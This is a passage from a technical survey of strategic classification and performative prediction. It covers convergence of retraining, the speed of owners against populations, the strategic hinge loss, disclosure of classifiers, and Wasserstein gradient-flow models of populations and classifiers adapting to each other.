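$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

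If the data come from a population that always best-responds, a stable classifier and the population's response to it form a Nash equilibrium. The optimal classifier is the one the owner would choose as Stackelberg leader. In the two-number model at $c=2$, the stable weight is $1/5$ and the optimal weight is $1/9$.

Retraining can stop only at a stable classifier. In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, the convergence condition from the two-number model is $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, $\beta$ is the bound on changes in the loss's slope, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature.

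If the deployed parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, its minimum then moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When this ratio is below 1, each retraining brings any two starting points closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that they all converge to the same classifier. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to that classifier by a factor of about a thousand.

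*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of the three conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data react abruptly. The owner predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. With squared error, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and no prediction is stable. The optimal prediction is one half, with a loss of one quarter.

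Retraining can also fail to converge when the loss is convex but has no minimum curvature, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. Suppose the loss is $\varepsilon\beta\theta\varphi$, where $\theta$ is the deployed parameter, $\varphi$ is its replacement, and both lie between $-1$ and 1. The only stable value is 0. From any other start, the loss is linear in $\varphi$, so retraining jumps to one end of the interval and then alternates between the two ends, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

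Later work has relaxed these conditions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and prove convergence for a broader class of problems. In the two-number model, a lender that fits its weight to a running average of past and present inflation in effect takes the smaller steps that made retraining converge at $c=2$, which may be why using older data helps. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the classifier's predictions instead of its parameters. This is closer to how people behave, because they don't react to a neural network's internal numbers.

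Most of these models still assume that the population has finished reacting each time the owner retrains. Online platforms often retrain before then, since they can do so within hours while their users take weeks to change their habits.

### Speed as the owner's choice

Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and let the owner choose how fast to update. The population revises its features at a fixed pace. An owner that updates more slowly than the population is **proactive**, and one that updates faster is **reactive**. Each **epoch** consists of one update by the slower side followed by $\tau$ updates by the faster side.

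Let $\theta$ stand for the classifier's parameters and $\mu$ for the population's joint change of features. The owner's loss is $L(\mu,\theta)$ and the population's is $R(\mu,\theta)$. Suppose an email provider leaves its filter in place for months. Spammers can try many variations against the same $\theta$, so it makes sense for them to choose the ordinary best response to it.

Now suppose the provider retrains every couple of hours and the spammers revise their emails once a week. By the time they count the week's clicks, the filter has already adapted to the new emails. The loss they experience is no longer $R(\mu,\theta)$ with the old filter but

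$$R(\mu,\theta_{BR}(\mu)),$$

where $\theta_{BR}(\mu)$ is the provider's best response to $\mu$. Minimising this is exactly the problem that a Stackelberg leader solves. The owner's speed has therefore made the spammers the leaders, even though nobody announced anything first.

People may not make good use of that position, so Zrnic and colleagues assume that they learn with **no regret**, meaning that over time the population's average loss approaches the loss of the best single action it could have repeated throughout. When the owner is proactive, the population has to achieve this within each epoch, against a fixed classifier, and gradient descent is enough if its loss is convex. When the owner is reactive, the population has to achieve it across epochs, and each action counts at the loss it brings after the owner has retrained. People can do this without knowing how the owner retrains,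 by trying actions and observing the results, provided that the possible actions are bounded and the loss changes at a limited rate.

### What the theorems guarantee

Three theorems describe where these dynamics lead. Theorem 3.1 concerns a proactive owner that cannot calculate the population's response and has to learn from measured losses. At the start of epoch $t$, the owner moves its current parameters $\varphi_t$ a small distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u_t$ and deploys the result. At the end of the epoch it updates

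$$\varphi_{t+1}=\varphi_t-\eta_t\,\frac d\delta\,L(\bar\mu_t,\varphi_t+\delta u_t)\,u_t,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\bar\mu_t$ is the population's average action during the epoch. If this takes the parameters outside the allowed set, the owner moves them back to the nearest allowed point. High losses push the parameters away from the direction that preceded them more strongly than low losses do. Averaged over many directions, the steps follow the slope of the loss that remains after people have reacted.

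The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate with the population's action. It also assumes that the loss after the population's response is convex in $\theta$ and changes at a limited rate with $\theta$, and that both sides choose from bounded sets. As epochs become very long, the owner's expected excess loss over $T$ epochs, compared with deploying the leader's optimal classifier throughout, is at most proportional to $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$. The bound on the average excess per epoch therefore falls only as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many epochs.

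Theorem 3.4 shows that epochs of a fixed length can be enough. It assumes that people follow gradient descent on a smooth loss whose slope does not flatten out before the minimum, and that their best response changes at a limited rate as $\theta$ changes. They also have to start each epoch where they finished the last one. The required length is

$$\tau>\frac{\log(\beta/\gamma)}{\log\big(1/(1-\gamma\eta)\big)},$$

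where $\beta$ bounds how fast the slope of the population's loss changes, $\gamma$ measures how firmly the slope points to the minimum, and $\eta$ is the population's step size, which must be below $1/\beta$. With $\beta=10$, $\gamma=1$ and $\eta=0.05$, this comes to 45 steps. The population's incomplete reactions then add an error that grows only like $\sqrt T$, so the owner's rate of $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ still holds. If people started afresh in every epoch, the extra error could grow in proportion to $T$.

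Theorem 3.6 covers the reactive owner. It assumes that the owner's retraining converges to its best response as the epoch gets longer, that the population has no regret, and that the population's next action depends continuously on the history. The population's possible actions must also form a closed and bounded set, and the losses at the two best responses must change at a limited rate. Under these assumptions, both sides' average losses converge to their values at the Stackelberg equilibrium with the population as leader. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It takes $\tau$ to infinity before the number of epochs, so it describes a classifier fully retrained after every move the population makes.

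### A regression with a budget of two

The reversal would matter little if the two orders gave the same result. Zrnic and colleagues compare them in a linear regression, where the owner predicts a number instead of a category. In one dimension, let the true outcome be the original feature times a coefficient of 1, plus noise. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Everyone wants a high prediction and can shift the feature by up to a budget of $B=2$ without changing the outcome. If the owner uses weight $\theta$ and people shift by $\mu$, its expected loss above the unavoidable noise is

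$$\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+\tfrac12(\mu\theta)^2 .$$

The population's loss is $-\mu\theta$, the negative of what the shift adds to the prediction.

If the owner leads, people shift by the full 2 whatever positive weight it chooses. The owner then minimises $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+2\theta^2$ by choosing a weight of 0.2. If the population leads, it expects the owner to respond to a shift of $\mu$ by refitting to $\theta=1/(1+\mu^2)$. The shift adds $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$ to the prediction, which is greatest at $\mu=1$. People therefore shift by only 1, half their budget, and the owner chooses a weight of 0.5.

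| Who leads | Weight | Shift | Owner's excess loss | Population's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Population | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

With a budget above 1, both sides do better when the population leads, as in the two-number model. With a budget of 1 or less, the order makes no difference, because people use the whole budget either way. The difference grows with the budget. At $B=10$, the owner's excess loss is 0.495 and people gain 0.099 when the owner leads. When the population leads, the excess loss stays at 0.25 and the gain at 0.5.

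The owner gains nothing from leading in this example because its weight does not affect how far people move. The pair in the first row is a Nash equilibrium because 0.2 is also the best weight for an owner that takes a shift of 2 as given.

The example also relies on a regression without a constant term. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so an owner that could add a constant to its predictions would subtract the shift and lose nothing in either order of play. The classification example is therefore better evidence.

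### Logistic regression

In that example the owner fits a logistic regression, and only people with label 0 can move, again within a budget. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, whatever the original data look like, neither side is worse off when the population leads than when the owner leads. The owner's half of the proof uses the fact that the owner's loss rises with $\mu^{\top}\theta$, the quantity the population wants to increase. People who respond to a given classifier therefore raise its loss as much as they can, and no shift they choose as leaders can raise it more. The population's half shows that the classifier the owner would choose as leader is also the owner's best response to the shift that this classifier provokes. As leaders, people can choose that same shift and get the same outcome, so they do at least as well.

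The theorem allows the two orders to tie, and simulations show when they do. In each simulation, 100 people had features drawn from two bell curves, one for each label. Over 50,000 epochs, the slower side used the algorithm with random directions and the faster side used gradient descent.

With one feature, epochs of 200 steps and a budget of 2, both sides did clearly better when the population led, provided 10 or 50 percent of people had label 1. The gap disappeared at 90 percent, where only a tenth of the population could move, and at every percentage when the budget was 1. Even where the two orders of play had the same limit, both sides generally did better after a finite number of epochs when the population led.

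A second set of simulations, with two features and epochs of 100 steps, replaced the budget with a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\|\mu\|^2$ on moving. At $\lambda=1$, the population again did better when it led, and so did the owner. The gap shrank as $\lambda$ and the share of people with label 1 rose, and it disappeared when $\lambda$ was 20 and the share was 90 percent. The advantage of letting the population lead thus depends on whether there is enough manipulation to restrain.

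### What the reversal depends on

In the simulations, the slow population used an algorithm that measures its loss after the owner has retrained, so it learned by design to anticipate the retraining. A slow population that does not anticipate it ends at the Nash equilibrium, as in the two-number model. In the regression example, this equilibrium is the first row of the table. A reactive owner therefore gains from its speed only if the population learns that restraint lowers its own loss.

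Even people who understand this may not be able to act on it. In the model, the population's shift is a single choice, but real applicants choose separately. Suppose everyone shifts by 1 and the weight is 0.5. One person who shifts by 2 raises his prediction by 1 instead of 0.5, and his data alone hardly affect the next retraining. If everyone does this, the weight falls to 0.2 and each person's prediction rises by only 0.4. To lead, the population needs a way to hold its members to the common plan.

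Some groups do manage to coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson of drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber, which raises fares when few drivers are available. Drivers occasionally logged off together to create a shortage, waited for fares to rise, and then logged back on. They acted as leaders because they chose their action for the reaction it would trigger. The case is good evidence that people can learn to anticipate a fast algorithm. It is weaker evidence on whether the algorithm's owner benefits, since the algorithm sets prices and the platform presumably did not want the shortage.

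The owner has to know how fast the population adapts before it can choose to be faster or slower. Zrnic and colleagues suggest that large technology companies could estimate this with the systems they already use to detect changes in their data. An owner that misjudges the population's speed may end up adapting at about the same speed, a case that none of the three theorems covers.

They also assume that the population's pace is fixed. If people can choose their pace, both sides may compete for the role they prefer. When both want to lead, each has a reason to wait for the other, and they may never interact. This conflict does not arise in the regression and logistic examples, because the owner is content to follow.

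The number of rounds is also a practical limit. If the slower side moved once a week, 50,000 epochs would take about 960 years. People may find a good action much sooner by reasoning about the algorithm, as the drivers did, but the theorems do not cover this kind of learning.

### When a more flexible classifier does worse

The order of play also affects which kind of classifier the owner should use. When data are fixed and plentiful, a more flexible family of classifiers can never do worse, because it contains all the simpler ones. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that this remains true if the owner leads, but can fail if the owner follows or if play ends at a Nash equilibrium.

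Their main theorem concerns games with a single Nash equilibrium, under smoothness and convexity conditions. This equilibrium must not lie at the edge of the owner's options, and the population's response there must depend on the classifier. If some other pair of choices would give the owner a strictly lower loss without harming the population, the owner can reach a new equilibrium with a lower loss by ruling out some of its own classifiers in advance.

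The two-number lender shows how this works, although its loss does not meet all the convexity conditions. At $c=2$, play ends at a weight of $1/5$ and a loss of 0.48. Suppose the lender adopts software that caps the feature's weight at $1/9$. Applicants then inflate by $2/9$. The lender would now prefer a weight of $5/9$, but the cap prevents this, so neither side moves and the loss is 0.444. The cap gives the lender the result it would have had as leader. To choose the right cap, however, the lender has to know how applicants respond. Constructing the restriction in Handina and Mazumdar's theorem also requires such knowledge.

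In one of their examples, people object to the use of certain features. If the classifier uses those features, a share $\alpha$ of the data turns into random noise. If it does not, everyone reports truthfully. Suppose there are two categories and the restricted classifier, which ignores those features, is wrong on 10 percent of truthful cases. Even the best classifier is wrong on half of the noise, so the flexible classifier, which uses the features, has the higher error rate once noise makes up more than a fifth of the data.

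## 2022: populations that want accurate predictions

A shopper who uses an online retailer's coat suggestions wants them to be accurate, and so does the retailer. Most models of strategic classification left out such people by assuming that everyone wants a positive decision. Sundaram and colleagues had already dropped that assumption by letting each person prefer either label, and in 2022 Levanon and Rosenfeld went on to study people who prefer the correct one.

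### One response rule for several aims

In their model, a person with original features $x$ changes them to

$$x'=\arg\max_{v}\;\tilde u_h(v,s)-c(x,v),$$

where $h$ is the classifier and $c$ the cost of the change. The symbol $s$ stands for private side information, which the person uses but the classifier never receives, such as the person's own label or past purchases. The function $\tilde u_h$ is perceived utility, the benefit the person expects from the new features. That expectation can be wrong, so the response may not be the best one in fact.

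Changing this one function changes the kind of population. Below, $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $y$ is the true label, and $\tilde y$ is what the person believes it to be.

| What the person wants | Perceived utility |
|---|---|
| Approval | $\mathbb 1[h(v)=1]$ |
| An error | $\mathbb 1[h(v)\neq y]$ |
| An accurate prediction | $\mathbb 1[h(v)=\tilde y]$ |

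In these three cases the person subtracts half the cost, so they will make a move with a cost of up to 2. The side information can also be a guess about the classifier, as when applicants have to work out a secret scoring rule.

### A definition based on error rates

Levanon and Rosenfeld call a task incentive-aligned if some classifier $h$ does at least as well on modified features as the best classifier does on unmodified ones:

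$$\Pr[h(x')\neq y]\;\le\;\min_{h'}\Pr[h'(x)\neq y].$$

The definition does not mention what people want, and it counts a tie as alignment. The lender's task is therefore aligned, even though all the applicants wanted approval, because after raising its threshold from 650 to 670 the lender made exactly the errors it would have made if nobody had moved. Such cases are not unusual. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) notes that an owner who can predict people's responses can completely cancel the effect of gaming on accuracy if the cost of moving depends only on the distance moved.

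A strict improvement is therefore better evidence of shared aims. If people want approval and can all move equally far, they all shift in the same direction, so any threshold sorts them just as some other threshold would have sorted their original scores. If people want accurate predictions, two people with the same score may know different things about themselves, so one may cross the threshold while the other stays put. Their movement then adds information that the features lacked.

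The definition also covers only one round with a fixed set of people, so it does not address whether repeated adjustment converges or whether dissatisfied users stay.

### Users with an imperfect idea of their own label

In the noisy-label setting, each person's belief is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the features. People who can afford to cross the classifier's boundary end up with the label they believe is theirs. For everyone else, the original features decide. The error rate is therefore

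$$\varepsilon\,\Pr[\text{within reach}]+\Pr[\text{out of reach and misclassified}].$$

Suppose a language school uses a questionnaire score to place 100 students in a beginners' or an advanced course. The right course is worth 1 to a student, and the effort of changing the score subtracts 0.1 per point, so students will change their scores by at most 10 points. Sixty students are within 10 points of the cut-off and forty are further away. If nobody changes their score, the school misplaces 18 of the sixty and 2 of the forty, and no other cut-off would misplace fewer.

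Now suppose each student has a 90 percent chance of identifying the right course. On average, 16.2 of the 18 misplaced students near the cut-off move to the correct side, and 4.2 of the 42 correctly placed students there move to the wrong side. That leaves 6 errors near the cut-off, and the total falls from 20 to 8.

The students' judgement alone would have misplaced 10. The school's predictions improve on it because the school is wrong about only 5 percent of the students who are out of reach, while the students are wrong 10 percent of the time. If students were wrong only 2 percent of the time, choosing for themselves would produce 2 errors instead of 3.2, although the task would still meet the definition of aligned.

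At this cut-off, the moves reduce errors if students misjudge themselves less than 30 percent of the time. At 40 percent, errors would rise to 26, and the school would have to look for a cut-off with fewer students nearby. In a simulation with two features, Levanon and Rosenfeld found alignment at most noise levels between zero and one half.

However, the assumption that mistakes are independent of the features is doubtful, because students near the cut-off may be especially likely to be unsure where they belong. Only the beliefs of students within reach of the cut-off affect the result, so if these students are wrong 30 percent of the time, the improvement disappears, even if everyone else is always right.

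### Users who learn from past experience

Shoppers may not know in advance whether they will like a coat, but they know which coats they liked before. In the second setting that Levanon and Rosenfeld study, a shopper has tried $n$ items $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and formed opinions $y_1,\dots,y_n$. He adjusts his profile to maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbb 1[h(v,a_j)=y_j]-\tfrac12c(x,v).$$

He changes the profile, as far as the effort is worthwhile, until the website would have been right about the coats he already knows. He is in effect training his own classifier on a few examples of his own taste, whereas the website has data on many other shoppers.

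### Publishing the model

People can correct a classifier's mistakes only if they know how it will react to their changes. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore argue that the owner of an aligned system should explain its model clearly. Suppose the language school's cut-off is 50, but an advanced student with a score of 45 thinks it is 48. She raises her score to 48 and still ends up in the beginners' course. But the argument assumes that people know enough about themselves. If 40 percent of the students near the cut-off misjudged their level, publishing the cut-off would increase the school's errors.

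Keeping a classifier secret can make it less accurate, even when people want approval and the owner therefore has a reason to hide it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the extra error that a classifier designed for informed applicants makes when applicants have to estimate it from examples. On 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, with simulated responses, the extra error was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples and still about 4 points when each saw 4,096.

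A small misunderstanding of the threshold can have a large effect. If the lender's threshold is 670 but the deserving applicants with scores between 650 and 670 all believe it is 660, none of them reaches 670, and the lender rejects the whole group. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy reduced the error, so the effect of secrecy depends on the data.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past classifiers. In the worst case, hiding the current classifier multiplies the owner's mistakes by a factor on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of its weight that a classifier keeps from one round to the next. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is roughly ten. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of applicants who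 can all make themselves look the same.

Partial disclosure can lead users to do more than they need to. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, users know only a set of classifiers that might apply, and they prepare for the worst one. An applicant who hears that the threshold is between 660 and 670 would aim for 670, even if 660 would have been enough.

### Why the hinge loss fails

Training usually minimises a substitute for the number of errors, such as the logarithmic loss in the loan example. For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of $w^\top x$, another common choice is the hinge loss,

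$$\max\{0,\;1-y\,w^\top x\},$$

with labels of $1$ and $-1$. It reaches zero only when a decision is correct with room to spare. Together with a penalty on large weights, it favours a wide margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Classifiers with wide margins tend to work well on new data.

Simply replacing $x$ with the modified features $x'$ in this loss can make the margin useless for choosing between classifiers. People who move go no further than they need to, so they stop exactly at the boundary, and the margin is zero as soon as one person moves. Many different classifiers may then separate the modified training data perfectly, all with a margin of zero. Levanon and Rosenfeld show that this set of classifiers is largest when everyone knows their own label and wants an accurate prediction.

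Their solution is to measure distances from the original features. Apart from ties at the boundary, the final decision is correct exactly when $y(w^\top x+2\tilde y\|w\|)>0$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. This leads to the strategic hinge loss,

$$\max\{0,\;1-y(w^\top x+2\tilde y\|w\|)\}.$$

The extra term shifts the boundary by 2 units, the distance a person is willing to move. The table compares the two losses for three people with one feature, $w=1$ and a boundary at 0. All three know that their label is 1.

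| Original feature | Feature after the response | Ordinary hinge loss on the new feature | Strategic hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −2.1 | −2.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The ordinary hinge loss is 1 for the first two people, although a slightly different boundary would put the second out of reach. It jumps to 3.1 for the third, who started only 0.2 further away. The strategic hinge loss rises gradually over the same range, and training with it doesn't require working out anyone's response.

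Replacing $\tilde y$ with 1 gives the formula for approval-seekers, and replacing it with $-y$ gives the formula for error-seekers. For error-seekers, the extra term adds $2\|w\|$ inside the braces and the loss stays convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. For accuracy-seekers who know their label, the term subtracts $2\|w\|$, and the loss is no longer convex. Alignment thus makes a lower error possible but can make the best classifier harder to find. This fits the contrast Sundaram and colleagues found between adversarial and general preferences.

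Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld extended the strategic hinge loss to other cost functions and corrected a mistake in Levanon and Rosenfeld's bound on the error on new data. They also showed that for any mistake in the assumed relative costs of changing different features, however small, there are populations of approval-seekers for which a classifier that would be perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the true costs.

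### What the experiments found

Levanon and Rosenfeld first compared the two losses on artificial data, with separate populations that wanted accuracy, approval or errors. On easy data, both losses led to nearly the best possible accuracy when training used all the examples, but the strategic hinge loss needed fewer examples. On a harder task with approval-seekers, the ordinary loss on modified features never reached the best accuracy. This was probably because that loss is hard to minimise, since its accuracy on the training data ruled out overfitting.

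The second experiment used real ratings of 300 coats by 290 people, who had each rated 40. Simulated shoppers adjusted their profiles to fit their past experiences. The strategic method was compared with an ordinary hinge classifier trained as if nobody would adjust their profile. When shoppers used the same squared loss that the system assumed, the strategic method improved accuracy by 5.7 percent with 12 past experiences and by 6.4 percent with 24. When they used a hinge or logistic loss instead, the gain was 3.8 percent with 12 experiences and then levelled off. Shoppers and the system therefore both benefit if the system reveals which loss it assumes. Even the ordinary classifier became more accurate when shoppers adjusted their profiles.

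These figures show what shoppers could achieve if they followed the response rule. The experiment simulated every profile change, so it did not test whether real shoppers would take the trouble to follow the rule.

### Shared accuracy, private costs

The language school's students bear the burden of improving its accuracy. On average 20.4 of them move, which leads to 12 more correct placements, worth 12 in total. If the average move is 5 points, moving takes 10.2 off that total, and the students gain 1.8 as a group. If it is 7 points, moving takes off about 14.3, and they lose 2.3, although the school's errors fall just as much.

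The students lose because each treats her own judgement as certain. When a student near the cut-off disagrees with the questionnaire, she is right in 16.2 of 20.4 cases, so moving is worth only 0.59 on average after subtracting the mistaken moves. A student who knew this would move by at most 5.9 points. The school minimises $L$ while the students minimise $L+C$, so it would still like her to move further in the same direction, since the longer moves correct more placements than they spoil.

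A conflict can remain even when nobody has to spend money or effort to move, because a classifier often cannot be right about everyone. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) treats accuracy as a scarce resource that people value differently. Suppose a website can be right about either of two groups of shoppers but not both. One group has 60 members, who would each gain 1 from accurate predictions, and the other has 40, who would each gain 3. The most accurate classifier serves the 60, but serving the 40 produces twice the total benefit. If the website asks people how much they value accuracy, everyone has a reason to name the highest possible figure, which makes the answers useless.

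Sadi and colleagues therefore hold an auction during training. Each user who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it, which makes an honest bid the best strategy. In the example nobody pays, because the bids of any 39 of the smaller group's 40 members add up to 117, which already exceeds the other group's total of 60. Sadi and colleagues prove that for common linear methods such as logistic regression, the expected number of paying users stays below a constant, however large the training set. People who use the classifier after training pay nothing.

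*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment by the users' welfare instead of the classifier's error. Users want their loans approved, but changing some features, such as income, also makes them more likely to repay. Incentives are aligned if users as a group are no worse off once the institution starts to anticipate their responses. Under the paper's assumptions, users who care only about approval end up worse off because the institution becomes more demanding, while users who also count the later harm of a default can gain.

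For example, let approval be worth 1, and suppose that among 100 applicants the stricter rule has these effects:

- 20 who would have gamed the old rule and defaulted now improve enough to repay.
- 10 who would have defaulted no longer get a loan.
- 2 who would have repaid no longer get one either.
- Applicants together spend 4 more on changing their features.

The group gains if the harm of a default to the borrower is greater than $(4+10+2)/(20+10)$, or about 0.53. Applicants may therefore be better off with the stricter rule even when a default does less harm than approval does good.

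When users' aims differ more from the learner's, they may prefer to control what the learner finds out. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives them methods for choosing which information to release, so their protection does not depend on the learner's restraint. The methods assume that users know how likely the learner is to favour each possible classifier, and a learner could use the same model to counter them.

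## 2023: modelling the whole distribution, and what alignment guarantees

Levanon and Rosenfeld's definition of alignment covers a single round, so it leaves open whether a classifier and a cooperative population eventually settle if both keep adjusting. In 2023, Conger and colleagues gave conditions under which both settle. Their model of retraining also tracks the number of people at every value of the features, whereas several earlier models tracked only the population's average.

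An average can hide changes that affect a classifier's decisions. Suppose 100 applicants all score 640 and need 650 to qualify. If everyone gains 5 points, the average rises to 645 and nobody qualifies. If 50 people gain 10 points and the others gain none, the average is again 645, but 50 people qualify.

### The energy, term by term

The model divides people into two groups by true label. The strategic group, with distribution $\rho$, changes its features, while the fixed group, with distribution $\pi$, does not. In the loan example, the strategic group is the applicants who would default, and the fixed group is those who would repay.

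The lender's loss has three terms:

$$L(\rho,x)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\rho}\,f_1(z,x)+\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}\,f_2(z,x)+\frac\beta2|x-x_0|^2 .$$

The function $f_1(z,x)$ is the loss on a strategic person with features $z$, and $\mathbb E_{z\sim\rho}$ averages it over the strategic group. The second term is the average loss over the fixed group. The last term penalizes the lender for moving away from its starting threshold $x_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

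The population's cost has two terms:

$$C(\rho)=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,|\,\tilde\rho)+\frac12\iint W(z-z')\,d\rho(z)\,d\rho(z').$$

The first contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\int\rho\log(\rho/\tilde\rho)$, which measures how much the population differs from the reference distribution $\tilde\rho$ and is zero when the two are equal. If the reference has half the people in each of two score bands and the population has three quarters in one of them, the divergence is 0.13. The distance between the bands does not affect this figure, though it does affect the cost of moving in the model of Hardt and colleagues. The divergence is infinite if anyone has a score that nobody in the reference has.

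The second term describes how people influence one another, for instance by exchanging advice about their applications. People lower the energy by becoming more alike if $W$ grows with distance, and by moving apart if it shrinks. With $W(z)=z^2/2$ and a single feature, the term is half the population's variance.

The aligned energy is $L+C$ and the competing energy is $L-C$. Written out, with boxes around the signs that differ, they are

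$$\begin{aligned}
G_a&=\mathbb E_\rho f_1+\mathbb E_\pi f_2+\frac\beta2|x-x_0|^2\;\boxed{+}\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho|\tilde\rho)\;\boxed{+}\;\frac12\iint W\,d\rho\,d\rho,\\
G_c&=\mathbb E_\rho f_1+\mathbb E_\pi f_2+\frac\beta2|x-x_0|^2\;\boxed{-}\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho|\tilde\rho)\;\boxed{-}\;\frac12\iint W\,d\rho\,d\rho .
\end{aligned}$$

The lender lowers the energy in both cases. An aligned population lowers $G_a$, while a competing one raises $G_c$.

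Aligned objectives are an odd assumption for loan applicants who would default, because those applicants would have to prefer being refused to getting a loan they cannot repay. Conger and colleagues have recommender systems in mind for the aligned case. The lender is still a convenient mathematical example because its classifier is a single number.

### How far apart two populations are

The two sides move in the direction that changes the energy fastest, and "fastest" requires a distance between distributions. The model uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance people have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

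$$W_2(\rho,\rho')^2=\min_{\gamma}\int|z-z'|^2\,d\gamma(z,z').$$

The plan $\gamma$ specifies how many people move from each $z$ to each $z'$. Its totals must match $\rho$ at the start and $\rho'$ at the end.

Suppose two applicants have scores of 640 and 660, and the target is one applicant at 650 and one at 670. If both move up by 10 points, the root-mean-square distance is 10. If the first moves up to 670 and the second drops to 650, it is about 22. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the smaller of these, 10.

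### Steepest descent for a whole population

A gradient flow, as Santambrogio (2016), in *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows*, describes it, is a curve that starts at a given point and lowers a function as fast as possible. One can build it from small steps. From the current point $x_k$, the next point minimises

$$F(x)+\frac{|x-x_k|^2}{2\tau},$$

so it makes $F$ low without going far. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto applied this recipe to distributions. The next distribution minimises $G(\rho)+W_2(\rho,\rho_k)^2/(2\tau)$, and as $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the steps merge into a Wasserstein gradient flow. The distance term limits how much the population changes in one step. The Kullback-Leibler cost is separate from it and depends only on where people are, however slowly they got there.

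To find the direction of descent, one has to know how the energy changes when a few people move. The **first variation** $\delta_\rho G(z)$ gives the change in energy per unit of population added at $z$. It is the function that satisfies

$$\int\delta_\rho G(z)\,\psi(z)\,dz=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{G(\rho+\varepsilon\psi)-G(\rho)}{\varepsilon}$$

for every change $\psi$ that leaves the total number of people the same. If a small share $\varepsilon$ of the population moves from $z$ to $z'$, the energy changes by about $\varepsilon$ times the difference between $\delta_\rho G(z')$ and $\delta_\rho G(z)$. For the aligned energy, up to a constant,

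$$\delta_\rho G_a(z)=f_1(z,x)+\alpha\log\frac{\rho(z)}{\tilde\rho(z)}+\int W(z-z')\,d\rho(z').$$

The first term is the loss on a person at $z$. The second is high where the population is denser than the reference distribution, and the third depends on how far everyone else is from $z$.

Each person moves down the slope of this function, with velocity $v=-\nabla\delta_\rho G_a$. The distribution then changes according to

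$$\partial_t\rho=-\nabla\!\cdot(\rho v)=\nabla\!\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla\delta_\rho G_a\big).$$

*Mean-field Variational Inference via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2022) describes $\rho v$ in such equations as the flow of probability mass, and its divergence as the mass leaving a place minus the mass arriving there.

In the sequel, Conger and colleagues (2024) describe the same process for $N$ separate people. In the aligned case, person $i$ follows

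$$dz_i=-\nabla\big(f_1(z_i,x)-\alpha\log\tilde\rho(z_i)\big)dt-\frac1N\sum_k\nabla W(z_i-z_k)\,dt+\sqrt{2\alpha}\,dB_i ,$$

where $B_i$ is random noise. The constant $\alpha$ therefore has two effects. It pulls people towards scores that are common in the reference, and it makes them wander at random. Without a classifier or any interaction, these effects balance exactly at the reference distribution, so the population as a whole stays the same although its members keep moving.

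### The classifier as a point mass

Conger and colleagues (2023) represent the lender's single threshold $x$ as a distribution $\mu$ with all its mass at $x$, so that they can treat it the same way as the population's distribution of scores. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two such point masses is the ordinary distance between the thresholds. No term in the energy spreads $\mu$ out, so it remains a point mass and moves by ordinary gradient descent.

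The distance between two states of the whole system combines both parts:

$$\overline W^2=W_2(\rho,\rho')^2+|x-x'|^2 .$$

With this distance, the aligned lender and population together follow the steepest descent of a single function, $G_a$. Its value keeps falling until both sides stop, so they cannot cycle. The competing dynamics have no such function, because one side descends $G_c$ while the other ascends it. Conger and colleagues prove that these dynamics converge when one side is much faster, under an extra condition on the applicants' costs.

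### Convexity along the paths people take

Steepest descent could still end in a poor local minimum if the energy were not convex. An ordinary function is convex if its value partway along any line segment never exceeds the average of its values at the two ends, weighted by position. For distributions, convexity also depends on how we define the path from one distribution to another.

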